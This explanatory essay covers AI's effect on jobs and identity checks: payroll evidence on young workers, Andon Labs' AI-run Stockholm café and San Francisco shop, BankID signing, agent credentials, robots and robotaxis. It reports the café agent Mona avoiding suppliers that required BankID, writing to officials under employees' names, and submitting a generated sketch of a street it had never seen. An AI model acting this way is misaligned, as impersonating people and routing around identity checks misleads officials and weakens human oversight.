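Even a complete ban on dismissals would not keep the number of jobs steady. People retire, move away or find better jobs, and the employer can leave their posts empty. If 10% of the remaining staff leave each year, a department of 100 people has 90 after one year, 81 after two and about 73 after three. The share left after *t* years is 0.9^*t*, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years.

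If 20% of workers leave each year and are not replaced, which would not be unusual in a call centre, half the jobs would be gone in 3.1 years. At 5%, it would take 13.5 years. In the example with a $60,000 firing cost, an employer that can wait a few years for people to leave may never need to pay it.

Dismissal law protects only people who have been hired, so an employer can automate a vacant job without any firing cost. If someone resigns from the $60,000 job, the employer can buy the software for $20,000 and save $40,000 in the first year. Strong protection can also make employers more reluctant to hire, because a new recruit may be expensive to dismiss later. A new company has no staff to dismiss. Mint describes a software start-up in Guangzhou whose founder, John Xie, built an AI assistant called "Junior Researcher Zhang" to do market research instead of hiring someone. Xie thinks such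 assistants can replace interns and staff with up to two years' experience.

The dockworkers' contract does more for newcomers, since someone must fill a guaranteed operator's post when its holder retires. But at first it pays them much less than experienced dockworkers. In the contract's first year, the starting rate was $27 an hour and the top rate was $45. By its last year, these rates will be $30 and $63. Newcomers can reach the top rate after four qualifying years.

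### Young workers in American payroll records

If employers respond to AI by not filling vacancies, young people should be affected first. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll processing company, covering millions of American workers up to June 2026.

The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of their tasks a language model could help with. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 employed at the start, there were now 89 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the others. The study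 reports a gap of 19% because 89 is 19% less than 110.

About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of these jobs. The gap has widened, though, from 15% in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, attributes the decline mainly to employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign of more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to assist their own work. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

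The same summary gives some of the best reasons to doubt that AI explains all this. The gap shrinks once the researchers control for education, so part of it may reflect a bad few years for graduates in general. Some of the gap appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, so companies using ADP may not be typical.

One of the study's main checks addresses the possibility that young people in exposed jobs might happen to work for companies that are cutting back on everyone. The first version of the study (2025) allowed for this and still found a 13% relative decline in the most exposed occupations. After improvements to the data, such estimates still show a decline, but they depend more on how the researchers choose to calculate them.

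Higher interest rates are another possible cause, because companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. The researchers reply that the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology companies. They also cite American government data with a broadly similar pattern by age and industry. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar drops in the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and Britain, beginning in 2022. But ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so a decline that began earlier needs another explanation.

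AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but these data can't show how much. They also can't show that firing costs pushed the adjustment onto young people, since most American employers could have dismissed experienced staff quite cheaply. Employers may have kept experienced staff because they were more useful. The study finds that employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice, which AI has more trouble reproducing than knowledge from textbooks.

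Dismissing long-serving staff costs more in China, so the effect on newcomers might be stronger there. Human resources managers at some Chinese technology companies told Mint that their firms had become less willing to hire inexperienced people. National figures don't help test this. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who are not students was 18% in September 2026, according to World Journal's *因應AI搶飯碗 中國開發相關新職缺管控失業*, only 0.3 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and China's economy has been sluggish for other reasons.

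### A wage or a say

Zhou gave human feedback on a chatbot by judging whether its answers were accurate, legal and respectful of people's privacy. The ruling got him money, but his employer could keep using AI to check the answers. The judges had to decide whether the dismissal was lawful, which didn't require them to consider whether the software checked the answers as well as Zhou had.

Chinese law lets an unlawfully dismissed worker ask for the job back instead of compensation, unless the contract can no longer be performed. Reinstatement might not have helped Liu much, since Liu's whole department no longer existed. A worker who returns on full pay may also find that software now makes the decisions. The law can require a company to pay workers, offer them retraining and consult them about a new post, but it doesn't require the company to take their advice about the work.

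Zhou had a say over his own terms. He could refuse the pay cut, and doing so eventually cost the company a good deal. But once the software worked, he could no longer withhold anything the company needed.

The dockworkers bargained while the ports still needed them. They used a strike that stopped cargo to influence which machines employers could buy and how much control operators would have. Under the contract, the union learns about a machine before the employer buys it, whereas Zhou had to go to arbitration to learn why he had lost his job. A crane operator who controls the load can also stop it if something looks dangerous, and severance pay doesn't provide that kind of influence.

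Unions don't always win a say over new technology. Shipping containers greatly reduced the work of packing and unpacking cargo on the docks, and since 1960 shipping lines have paid the ILA's members a royalty on containers that dockworkers don't pack or unpack. Two of these royalties, at $1 a ton each, still supplement dockworkers' wages, so a container with 20 tons of cargo can bring in $40. The royalties gave dockworkers a share of the gains from containers, but none of the work that had moved elsewhere.

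The union uses its influence on behalf of its members, so it has every reason to defend jobs they value even where a machine would be safer or cheaper. A shop waiting for a delivery has no vote on crane staffing. Dockworkers can also lose bargaining power gradually. Ports may add yard cranes throughout the contract, each with an operator but perhaps with fewer people around it, so a strike after the no-strike promise expires in 2030 could do less damage than the last one.

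## Proof of identity: the AI-run café in Stockholm

In Sweden, much paperwork requires a specific person to approve it by phone with BankID, the country's main electronic ID. In spring 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. The company had already tried a shop in San Francisco. Mona could send emails, spend money and talk on the phone, but it had no BankID.

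### A lease, 300,000 kronor and a list of tasks

Andon Labs found the premises, then gave the agent the lease and some starting money and told it to run the café profitably, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) puts the starting money at 300,000 kronor, about $28,000. Human baristas make and serve the coffee. The agent, which at first ran on Google's Gemini model, oversees almost everything else, according to PBS's *The barista is human*.

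Mona began by analysing the lease and listing what had to happen before the café could open. The urgent items included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approval for various things and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Most of what outsiders know about the next few weeks comes from a post that Andon Labs published on 4 May. The company benefits from the publicity, but the post is quite frank about the agent's mistakes. The main tasks went as follows:

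| Task | Did BankID stop the agent? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | The agent signed a three-year contract with Vattenfall |
| Internet | No | The agent arranged a connection with Bahnhof by email |
| Outdoor seating | No | The agent applied through a police website |
| Staff | No | The agent advertised, held interviews and chose two baristas |
| Supplies | No | The agent opened accounts with wholesalers and bakeries |
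| Business registration | Yes | The agent asked humans for help |
| Tax filings | Yes | The agent asked humans for help |

When Mona could choose a supplier, it looked for one that didn't require BankID. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a Croatian news report, says that Mona signed with Vattenfall immediately, without comparing prices, solely because Vattenfall didn't require it. The BankID requirement hardly delayed the café, but it probably led to a worse choice. If another company would have charged 200 kronor a month less, the café will overpay by 7,200 kronor over the contract.

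Companies with loose identity checks could win a lot of business this way if agents become common customers. Stricter rivals might then relax their checks, unless doing so would lose them more to fraud than they would gain in sales.

Hiring people required no electronic ID. Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed and rejected applicants with doctorates because they had too little experience making coffee. It first offered candidates interviews at the café, but switched to calls because it couldn't attend in person. But Andon Labs is the baristas' formal employer, so they have a human company to pursue if something goes wrong with their pay.

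The agent also wrote to officials under employees' names.

### The police sketch and the tax return

Mona applied for outdoor seating through a police website that didn't require BankID. It included a sketch it had generated of the location, although it had never seen the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision, and the application eventually succeeded. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this account from Andon Labs' post of the same name.

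The agent could use the police website without proof of identity, but somebody there evidently looked at the sketch and had the power to reject it, and that person's judgement changed the result. BankID ensured that a human took part in the tax filings, but not that the human checked the figures. An employee could have gone through every receipt or signed whatever Mona had prepared.

A competent reviewer therefore helps more than a login page if an office wants people to keep some control over its decisions. But a login page is cheaper, and it gives the office someone to contact when an application is false.

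### Officials and suppliers who had not agreed to take part

The police employee who dealt with the sketch hadn't volunteered for an AI experiment, and Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, thinks it's unethical to take up people's time this way. Mona also took up suppliers' time. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. It once placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours.

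A supplier can protect itself somewhat by charging for rushed changes or dropping a customer who causes too much trouble. Mona's ten orders cost the café $106 in delivery fees. The objection is stronger for the police, who can't turn away an applicant for being tiresome and don't earn more from a bad application than from a good one.

People also send in poor sketches, but someone who spends an hour drawing one has a reason to get it right the first time. If an agent can produce a sketch in seconds and an official needs ten minutes to check it, nearly all the time lost to a bad sketch is the official's. One café makes little difference, but a thousand agents each sending one bad sketch would use up about 167 hours of officials' time, or more than four working weeks for one person.

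Willison wants the operators of such experiments to approve any outgoing action that affects other people. Andon Labs runs the café to learn what an agent does unsupervised, and it would learn less under that rule. It could still have asked a few suppliers for consent beforehand, as researchers normally do with human subjects, and had an employee check anything addressed to a public authority.

### Few customers by November

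The café took in about 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks. Its novelty helped Mona make some unusual deals. One customer paid 9,000 kronor for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months.

By early June a screen in the café showed a balance of 18,486 kronor, so about 94% of the starting money had gone. Much of it went on setup costs, which a successful café might earn back over several years, but this one has not been on track to do so. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded the takings, before counting rent, wages or coffee beans.

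Pastries were going to waste in the summer, so Mona stopped ordering any fresh food to save money, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese report on the café from November. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. Rubel Ali, one of the baristas, said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, saying they would never return. Customers could complain to Mona through a telephone on the wall, but it only repeated the opening hours.

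These customers used both of Hirschman's options, exit and voice, without much effect. An ordinary café would eventually have to sell buns again or close, but Andon Labs doesn't regard this one as a commercial venture and can keep it open at a loss for as long as the results interest it. The staff have had more success. Another barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to end the practice.

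By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two managed the business. Grzelczak found the new model much fussier about stock and sales. The company can change models at any time, but no model can get a BankID, regardless of how good it is.

### How an electronic ID works

A consortium of banks developed BankID, and Swedes use it for online banking, public agencies and shops, as Monperrus, in *BankID digital exclusion*, explains in an essay critical of the system. Nearly all Swedish adults have it, according to Fortune's *Why going cashless has turned Sweden from one of the safest countries* (2024). Like most electronic IDs, it relies on a secret number, called a private key, that stays under one person's control:

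1. The person enrols. A bank checks a passport or an identity card and links the new ID to the person's Swedish identity number.
2. The person's phone holds the private key. The bank issues a certificate stating that a matching public key, which anyone may see, belongs to that person.
3. When the person wants to sign something, such as a tax return, the website sends a request to the phone, and the app shows what it is for.
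4. The person enters a code or uses a fingerprint or face scan. The phone then combines the private key with a short numerical summary of the document to produce a signature.
5. The website uses the public key to check that the signature fits both the document and the key. The certificate supplies the name.

RSA is a common method for the last two steps, and very small numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the summary of the document is 4. The phone multiplies seven 4s together, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the website multiplies three 16s together, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the summary, so the signature is valid. If someone has altered the document and its summary is now 5, the website will still get 4 from the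 signature and reject the document.

Anyone can work out the 7 from numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, and finding the private key from the public one is impractical with known methods. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that somebody used that person's key on that exact document. It generally binds the person, or the company they sign for, much as a handwritten signature would.

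An agent fails at the first step, enrolment, because it has no passport or identity number. It may understand Swedish tax law better than the clerk at the bank, but enrolment doesn't test ability, so a better model doesn't help. Most other barriers weaken as AI improves, because a better model can fill in a harder form or persuade a more sceptical supplier.

### What happens when a person approves everything

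The same design makes BankID easy to satisfy with very little human thought. The website can check that the signature is valid, but it can't check whether the signer read the document. An employee who approved one request every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and each signature would be as valid as if the employee had spent an hour on it. If the agent writes the documents and decides when to send the requests, the employee's work is close to that of a rubber stamp. (Approval without attention is an old problem for lawyers and doctors too.)

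Some people let others approve BankID requests for them. Länsstyrelsen, the Swedish county administration, describes Siw, an 81-year-old pensioner in Örebro who doesn't dare use BankID and lets her daughter take care of it. The daughter may well do what Siw would want, but Siw's bank receives only her signature, and it would receive the same signature if Siw gave her phone and code to an AI agent. Banks forbid customers to share a BankID, but this is hard to enforce within a family or a small office.

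A signer who is paying attention can also make a mistake. Fortune reports that Ellen Bagley, a 20-year-old, had just made her first sale on a second-hand clothing app when a message asked her to verify her details. Its link opened BankID, and she soon discovered she had been robbed. BankID had identified her correctly, but she had misunderstood what she was approving.

BankID gives the signer a chance to refuse, which could matter a good deal if a café's agent tried to borrow a million kronor. How well this check works depends largely on what the screen shows, as with a bank's payment requests, but at work it also depends on how many requests people get and whether they have time to read them. An employer could require approval only for a few important decisions a week.

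### Exams and interviews in person

Accountancy students have shown another limit of online identity checks. A student can log in under their own name, show a passport to the camera and sit the exam at home while a chatbot, out of view, answers the questions. Examiners need to know whose work they are marking, and proof of identity doesn't establish that.

In December 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body based in Britain with more than half a million students worldwide, announced that from March 2026 it would end the remote exams it had introduced during the pandemic in all but exceptional circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that cheating methods were developing faster than the safeguards against them. The organisation that runs the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, also decided to return most candidates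 to test centres from August 2026. It was worried about cheating in general, including the theft of questions, and not only about AI.

Employers had begun to make similar changes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one round of interviews in person to check that candidates had mastered the fundamentals. By then, software could feed a programmer answers during a video call. In a survey of 3,000 job candidates by the research firm Gartner, 6% admitted to interview fraud, such as posing as someone else or having someone else pose as them.

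A supervised exam protects human judgement better than a BankID prompt does, because it makes one identified person do the thinking for a few hours. It also demands more of students, who may have to travel to another city and pay for a hotel. Someone with a disability or young children may find this much harder than an exam at home. The exam also tests only what the student can do that day, and once qualified, the accountant can sign agent-prepared accounts without reading them.

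Some British restaurants are also going back to older methods, though less strict ones. 24tv.ua's *ШІ-боти почали зривати бронювання в ресторанах, і власники повертаються до телефонів*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by *The Guardian*, describes owners who prefer telephone bookings now that AI agents reserve tables online. They want to know who is coming, and an agent's booking doesn't mean anyone will turn up. The restaurateur Jeremy King says customers may find it easier to get the table they want by calling. But a phone call is weak proof that a person is involved. Dave Strauss, co-owner of a London restaurant, has taken a booking call from an almost human voice that said it was a bot when he asked.

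### Giving an agent limited powers of its own

Other people are trying to make identity systems work with agents, so that a person can openly give software some powers without lending it their whole identity. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues propose extending the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital credential would identify the user, a second would identify the agent, and a third, issued by the user, would state what the agent may do for them.

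Andon Labs could use such a credential to let Mona sign supply contracts worth up to 5,000 kronor a month and lasting no more than a year. An electricity company would check that the credential came from Andon Labs, that Mona's key had signed the contract, that the terms were within the limits and that nobody had cancelled the credential. Vattenfall would then have had to refuse the three-year contract that Mona signed. Mona could also have compared all the suppliers that accepted such credentials, instead of only those that didn't ask for BankID.

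This would remove much of the delay that BankID causes. It could also give people more influence than constant prompts do, because the manager would make one considered decision about limits instead of hundreds of hurried decisions about individual requests. But nobody would need to review what the AI does within those limits, as with a shopper's pre-approved grocery budget.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, lets customers authorise an agent's purchases in two ways. If the customer is present, they sign a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and the price. Otherwise they sign an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent buys when it finds something that meets them. Both mandates give the shop proof that the customer authorised the purchase, but the customer sees what they are buying beforehand only with a cart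 mandate.

Credentials that identify agents would also help the people who receive their messages. A police office could send agents' applications to a separate queue, limit their number or insist that a human confirm the sketch. Willison's objection would be somewhat weaker if officials could set terms for dealing with software, though each application would still take time to check.

European governments are building a system that might eventually carry such permissions. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app for official credentials, by the end of 2026. In a Swedish article from July, *Glöm din gamla plånka*, Cavling (2026) expects the introduction to begin in 2027. The wallet is meant to combine driving licences, identity cards, bank logins and electronic signatures. Banks and some other private companies will have to accept it by about the end of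 2027, so few Europeans could use it for much in early December 2026.

The law already provides for a wallet to hold proof that its owner may represent someone else, so an accountant could use one to file a client's tax return. But the law was written for representatives who are people or companies, and an AI agent is neither. Lawmakers could add a category for agents, or a company could issue its agent a narrower credential and hope that others accept it. The tax authority would still have to decide whether to accept a return from software and whether a person must read it first.

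## Physical work and delivery: an AI-run shop and driverless vehicles

A digital credential might let an agent order a crate of candles, but the agent would still need to hire a person or control a machine to unpack it. In 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, tested hiring at a shop in San Francisco, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carried passengers in driverless cars.

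### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent called Luna, opened on 1 April 2026 in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude.

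The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, say they have no plans for a chain of shops. They expect AI managers to become common whatever they themselves do, and they want to find out early how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have. They aren't neutral, though. Petersson has said on a podcast that the company's vision is to automate every part of an organisation.

Much of Luna's preparation involved no physical work. It designed the brand, picked the stock and set the prices and opening hours. It hired people for everything else. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna found painters on Yelp, a review site for local businesses, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished. A contractor put up the shelves and built the furniture. Luna then advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and chose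 two.

A human owner would probably have hired painters too. Most managers do little of the physical work they are responsible for, and anyone with a phone and a card could already hire workers through a large labour market. The lack of a body is therefore a weaker barrier to doing a manager's job than it first appears.

To buy something, a customer picks up a corded telephone and tells Luna, the AI that runs the shop, which item they want. Luna creates the sale on a nearby iPad, and the customer pays by card. The attendants greet people and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna watches through security cameras and messages the staff.

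Luna, the AI running the shop, has made some odd mistakes, such as ordering 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listing them as merchandise. It also failed to schedule anyone to work, and the shop stayed shut for three days because Luna, though running the whole time, couldn't open the door.

### How much the shop lost

NDTV reported that the shop had lost $13,000 by late April. After about four months it still had about $62,000 of its $100,000, though some later accounts give that figure as the loss. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German report by Schäfer from September, states that just under $62,000 remained, which means the balance had fallen by roughly $38,000. The German retail site etailment reports that a little over $60,000 remained and describes the fall as just under 40%. Both reports rely on the magazine *Spiegel*, so they are not independent, but the percentage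 makes it unlikely that $62,000 was the loss.

The true loss was probably larger than the fall in the balance. Schäfer reports about $25,000 in sales from 800 products and about $26,000 in fees to Anthropic for running the AI, while etailment puts both at around $20,000. On Schäfer's figures, the average sale brought in about $31 and the AI cost about $32.50 per sale, before rent, wages and the cost of the product itself.

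If the sales income went into the same account, the shop had spent about $63,000. Four months' rent would take $30,000 of that and the AI another $26,000. The remaining $7,000 couldn't have covered the stock, the painters, the shelves and four months' wages for at least two people, so Andon Labs must have been paying for some of this separately.

The AI bill came to about $6,500 a month, a little less than the rent. At that rate, Luna would cost $78,000 a year, so in the summer of 2026 it was not a cheap alternative to a human shop manager, although it also worked nights. The shop also still needed its attendants. AI gets cheaper quickly, and a more economical design might need far less computing to run a small shop.

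Luna's pricing probably contributed to the shop's losses. It priced Richard Rhodes' *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, though the printed price of $25 was visible under the shop's label, and it ordered much of its stock from Amazon, where its customers could shop too. This was poor retailing, but it had little to do with Luna's inability to do physical work, since a human who priced the same way would also have lost money.

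### Late arrivals and a dismissal

Luna was a lenient boss. etailment reports that Luna gave no warnings for 27 late arrivals. It also gave time off generously and told one employee who was running late not to stress, because anyone outside could wait a few minutes.

Luna had written a stricter policy itself. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Andon Labs says the employee handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. An AI model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a handbook from months ago affects its decisions only if the surrounding software retrieves it.

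One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had given this person increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training. This seems to conflict with etailment's account of 27 lapses and no warning, unless etailment counted only formal warnings.

Besides the employee's lateness, Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes a snack run on the company card that Luna approved and then forbade. The employee went anyway. On another occasion, Luna wrote "STOP" to prevent the same person from leaving the shop unattended.

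In August 2026 Andon Labs intervened by telling Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was really the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had said that the employee should get the news in a conversation, which meant one with a human, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

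Andon Labs announced that, to its knowledge, its AI boss, Luna, was the first to fire a human. This overstates Luna's role, since people raised the question, checked the answer and told the employee, and any of them could have changed the outcome. The company later replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones would also have chosen dismissal, while weaker ones hesitated more. The replays are better evidence of how a model responds when asked to review an employee than of whether it would start a review itself, which Luna hadn't done in months.

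Andon Labs thought Luna was then too quick to find a replacement. Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and might have been underqualified.

Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier. But he worries about models trained to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and etailment reports that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. A business that chose its AI manager by profit alone might get a much harsher one than Luna.

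Staff at Andon Market were well protected because Andon Labs chose to protect them. It is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. According to Fortune (2026), the company has promised that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, though it added "for now". It has had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the employees paid attention to it. American dismissal law is too weak to make another employer protect its staff in this way.

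### Price tags and other corrections

Luna originally wanted no price tags in the shop. Customers were supposed to pick up the telephone and ask about each product. The employees ignored this and labelled everything, although Luna still set the prices.

The employees could do this because they were physically in the shop. To remove the labels, Luna would have had to persuade them, threaten them or hire somebody else. In this case, the shop's need for human workers let the employees act on their own judgement, which helped customers who wanted to know the prices.

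Staff also brought in local artists and traders, whom Luna might not have found, to sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop, which now hosts craft evenings too. An employee puts anyone interested in touch with Luna, which negotiates the terms. Luna failed to get a permit for the awning and the shop sign, and the same employee thought a human manager would have sorted this out long ago.

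Some of this freedom came from weak supervision. One remaining employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Luna already has cameras and a record of every message, so a version with a better memory could check whether the staff had followed each instruction. The staff could still put up price tags, but they might be fired for doing so.

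### Hiring strangers for single errands

Andon Market's attendants have regular shifts and can learn how the shop works. An agent that needs someone for only ten minutes can use RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. The agent searches people's profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays when the work is done. Usually a company or developer has connected the agent to the site.

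JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives examples of the tasks, such as checking whether a shop's address exists and holding up a street sign for a photograph.

By July more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform, but signing up doesn't guarantee work. Soon after the launch, the site claimed over 70,000 registered people but only about 70 connected agents. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles at the time. Thirty people applied to collect a parcel from a post office for $40, yet the task remained undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

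It is also unclear how much of the hiring is done by agents. Researchers examined 303 tasks posted on the site and traced 99 of them, about a third, to software that submitted them directly. A person may have thought of some of those 99 and used a simple script to send them in, while an agent could have filled in the web form for some of the other 204. Posted tasks are also a poor measure of work done. The number of tasks completed and paid for would be much more useful.

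The mismatch between people and tasks affects how much influence workers have. An attendant at Andon Market who refuses to come in may leave the shop closed, but if one of thirty applicants for a $40 errand refuses, the agent can ask the other twenty-nine. Both jobs need a person, but the agent doesn't need any particular person for the errand, so one refusal has little effect on it.

Small tasks also make it harder for workers to see what their work is for. Someone asked to photograph a shopfront may not know whether the picture will be used to correct a map or in a lawsuit, so they can't easily object to the plan it serves. Human managers split up work this way too, but an agent can divide a job among fifty strangers with little extra effort, and the strangers never need to speak to each other.

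### A day in a shop run by robots

Machines could replace the attendants as well. In 2026 the Chinese company AgiBot livestreamed six of its G2 humanoid robots staffing a Shanghai shop for 24 hours, according to the Hungarian news report *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (Qubit, 2026). The robots greeted customers, made coffee, heated food, restocked shelves and cleaned. The organisers put obstacles in their way and asked them to tell ordinary cola from sugar-free.

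The robots completed 1,730 tasks, or about one per robot every five minutes. But 683 of these were greetings, which are the easiest part of a shop assistant's job to automate. The robots also served customers 369 times and produced 147 coffees and 167 portions of food.

Two of the six performed poorly. The restocking robot didn't track what was selling and left gaps on the shelves. The cleaning robot rolled out of the shop during the night, when the bin was full, and kept going.

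The event was an advertisement for AgiBot, which didn't publish maintenance costs or how many people helped behind the scenes. A shop owner would need both figures to compare a robot with an employee. Still, the robots could make coffee for a day in a real shop, which Luna couldn't do without its staff.

### Waymo's cars

Driverless cars are much further along. In November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

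Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, or 18 for every 100 those drivers would have had. Waymo made this comparison itself and has an interest in the result. The result also depends heavily on which drivers count as comparable, because city streets differ from country roads and taxis work at different hours from commuters. But a modest error in the benchmark wouldn't close the gap. If the true human figure were 60 crashes, Waymo's cars would still have had 70% fewer.

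The cars' 270 million miles are too few to establish how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so drivers with an average record would cause about three deaths over that distance. They would have about a one in twenty chance of causing none.

A count of injuries also doesn't cover everything people want from a driver. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. If so, these incidents would not count against it in its safety comparison. But a police officer who blocks a road relies on drivers to understand and stop, and most human drivers do, even if they have never seen that arrangement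 of patrol cars before.

After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which did not yet have a fix, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Licensing clearly slows the automation of driving. California's motor vehicle department decides whether a company's cars may drive without a person at the wheel, and a separate commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. These officials can restrict thousands of cars in an afternoon. They couldn't do that to thousands of human taxi drivers with different habits, and would have little reason to.

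Passengers have less say than they had with a human driver. They can choose the destination and ask the car to pull over, but they can't point out that the road ahead looks closed. However, a driverless car doesn't get tired, and removing the driver also removes some bad judgement, such as refusing to stop for someone because of their race.

### Delivery robots and drones

Delivery ought to be easier to automate than taxis because parcels don't need a comfortable ride. Robots have made millions of deliveries, but that is a small number for the delivery business. Starship Technologies, whose small wheeled robots carry food on university campuses and in some towns, had passed 9 million deliveries by October 2025, by its own count. Zipline, whose drones started out carrying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, announced its two-millionth delivery in January 2026. UPS delivers around 20 million parcels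 on an ordinary working day, about twice as many deliveries as Starship had made in more than a decade.

Delivery robots usually replace only part of the courier's work. A restaurant employee loads the meal into a Starship robot, and the customer has to come outside, unlock the lid with an app and take the meal out. This doesn't work for someone who can't manage the stairs.

The cost of a drone delivery depends heavily on how many drones one person may supervise. Suppose a supervisor costs $30 an hour and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. With one drone per supervisor, the labour costs $10 a delivery. With 20 drones, it costs 50 cents. The drone, batteries and maintenance cost the same per delivery in both cases, so a rule about supervision can determine whether the business makes money.

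Ordinary US rules for small commercial drones require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight and fly only one at a time, so delivery companies have needed special permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, the national aviation regulator. In August 2025 the agency proposed general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would replace much of this case-by-case approval. For drones, a single federal rule could remove the barrier nationwide.

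Permits for ground robots are more local. In December 2017, San Francisco limited delivery robots to nine citywide and three per company. They could operate only in areas with few pedestrians, and each needed a human chaperone nearby, which largely defeated the purpose of automating delivery. Pennsylvania gave delivery robots the status of pedestrians in 2020. A company whose robot works could therefore have a business in Pittsburgh but almost none in San Francisco.

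Local objections can also matter when someone else makes the formal decision. People in College Station, Texas, complained about the noise of Amazon's delivery drones, and in July 2024 the mayor wrote to the aviation regulator to oppose Amazon's plan for many more flights. Amazon later left the city. Many of the neighbours who complained weren't customers, so they had no purchases to withhold, but they could influence Amazon because its drones had to take off near their homes. A shopping agent can run on a distant server without disturbing anyone nearby, so it is unlikely to face this kind of objection.

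### How fast each can grow

A company with one working agent can start a second in minutes. Every copy needs computing, and a hundred agents with Luna's bill would cost $650,000 a month. But computing is easy to buy in large amounts, and the company doesn't have to interview the new managers or find them office space.

Attendants are harder to add. Each new shop needs at least one or two, and hiring many people in the same city can push up wages. Suppose a company has 100 couriers at $20 an hour and must offer $21 to attract 20 more. If it pays everyone the same, the new couriers cost $420 an hour and the raise for the others costs another $100, so each extra courier effectively costs $26 an hour. RentAHuman won't have this problem for a while because it has far more people than tasks.

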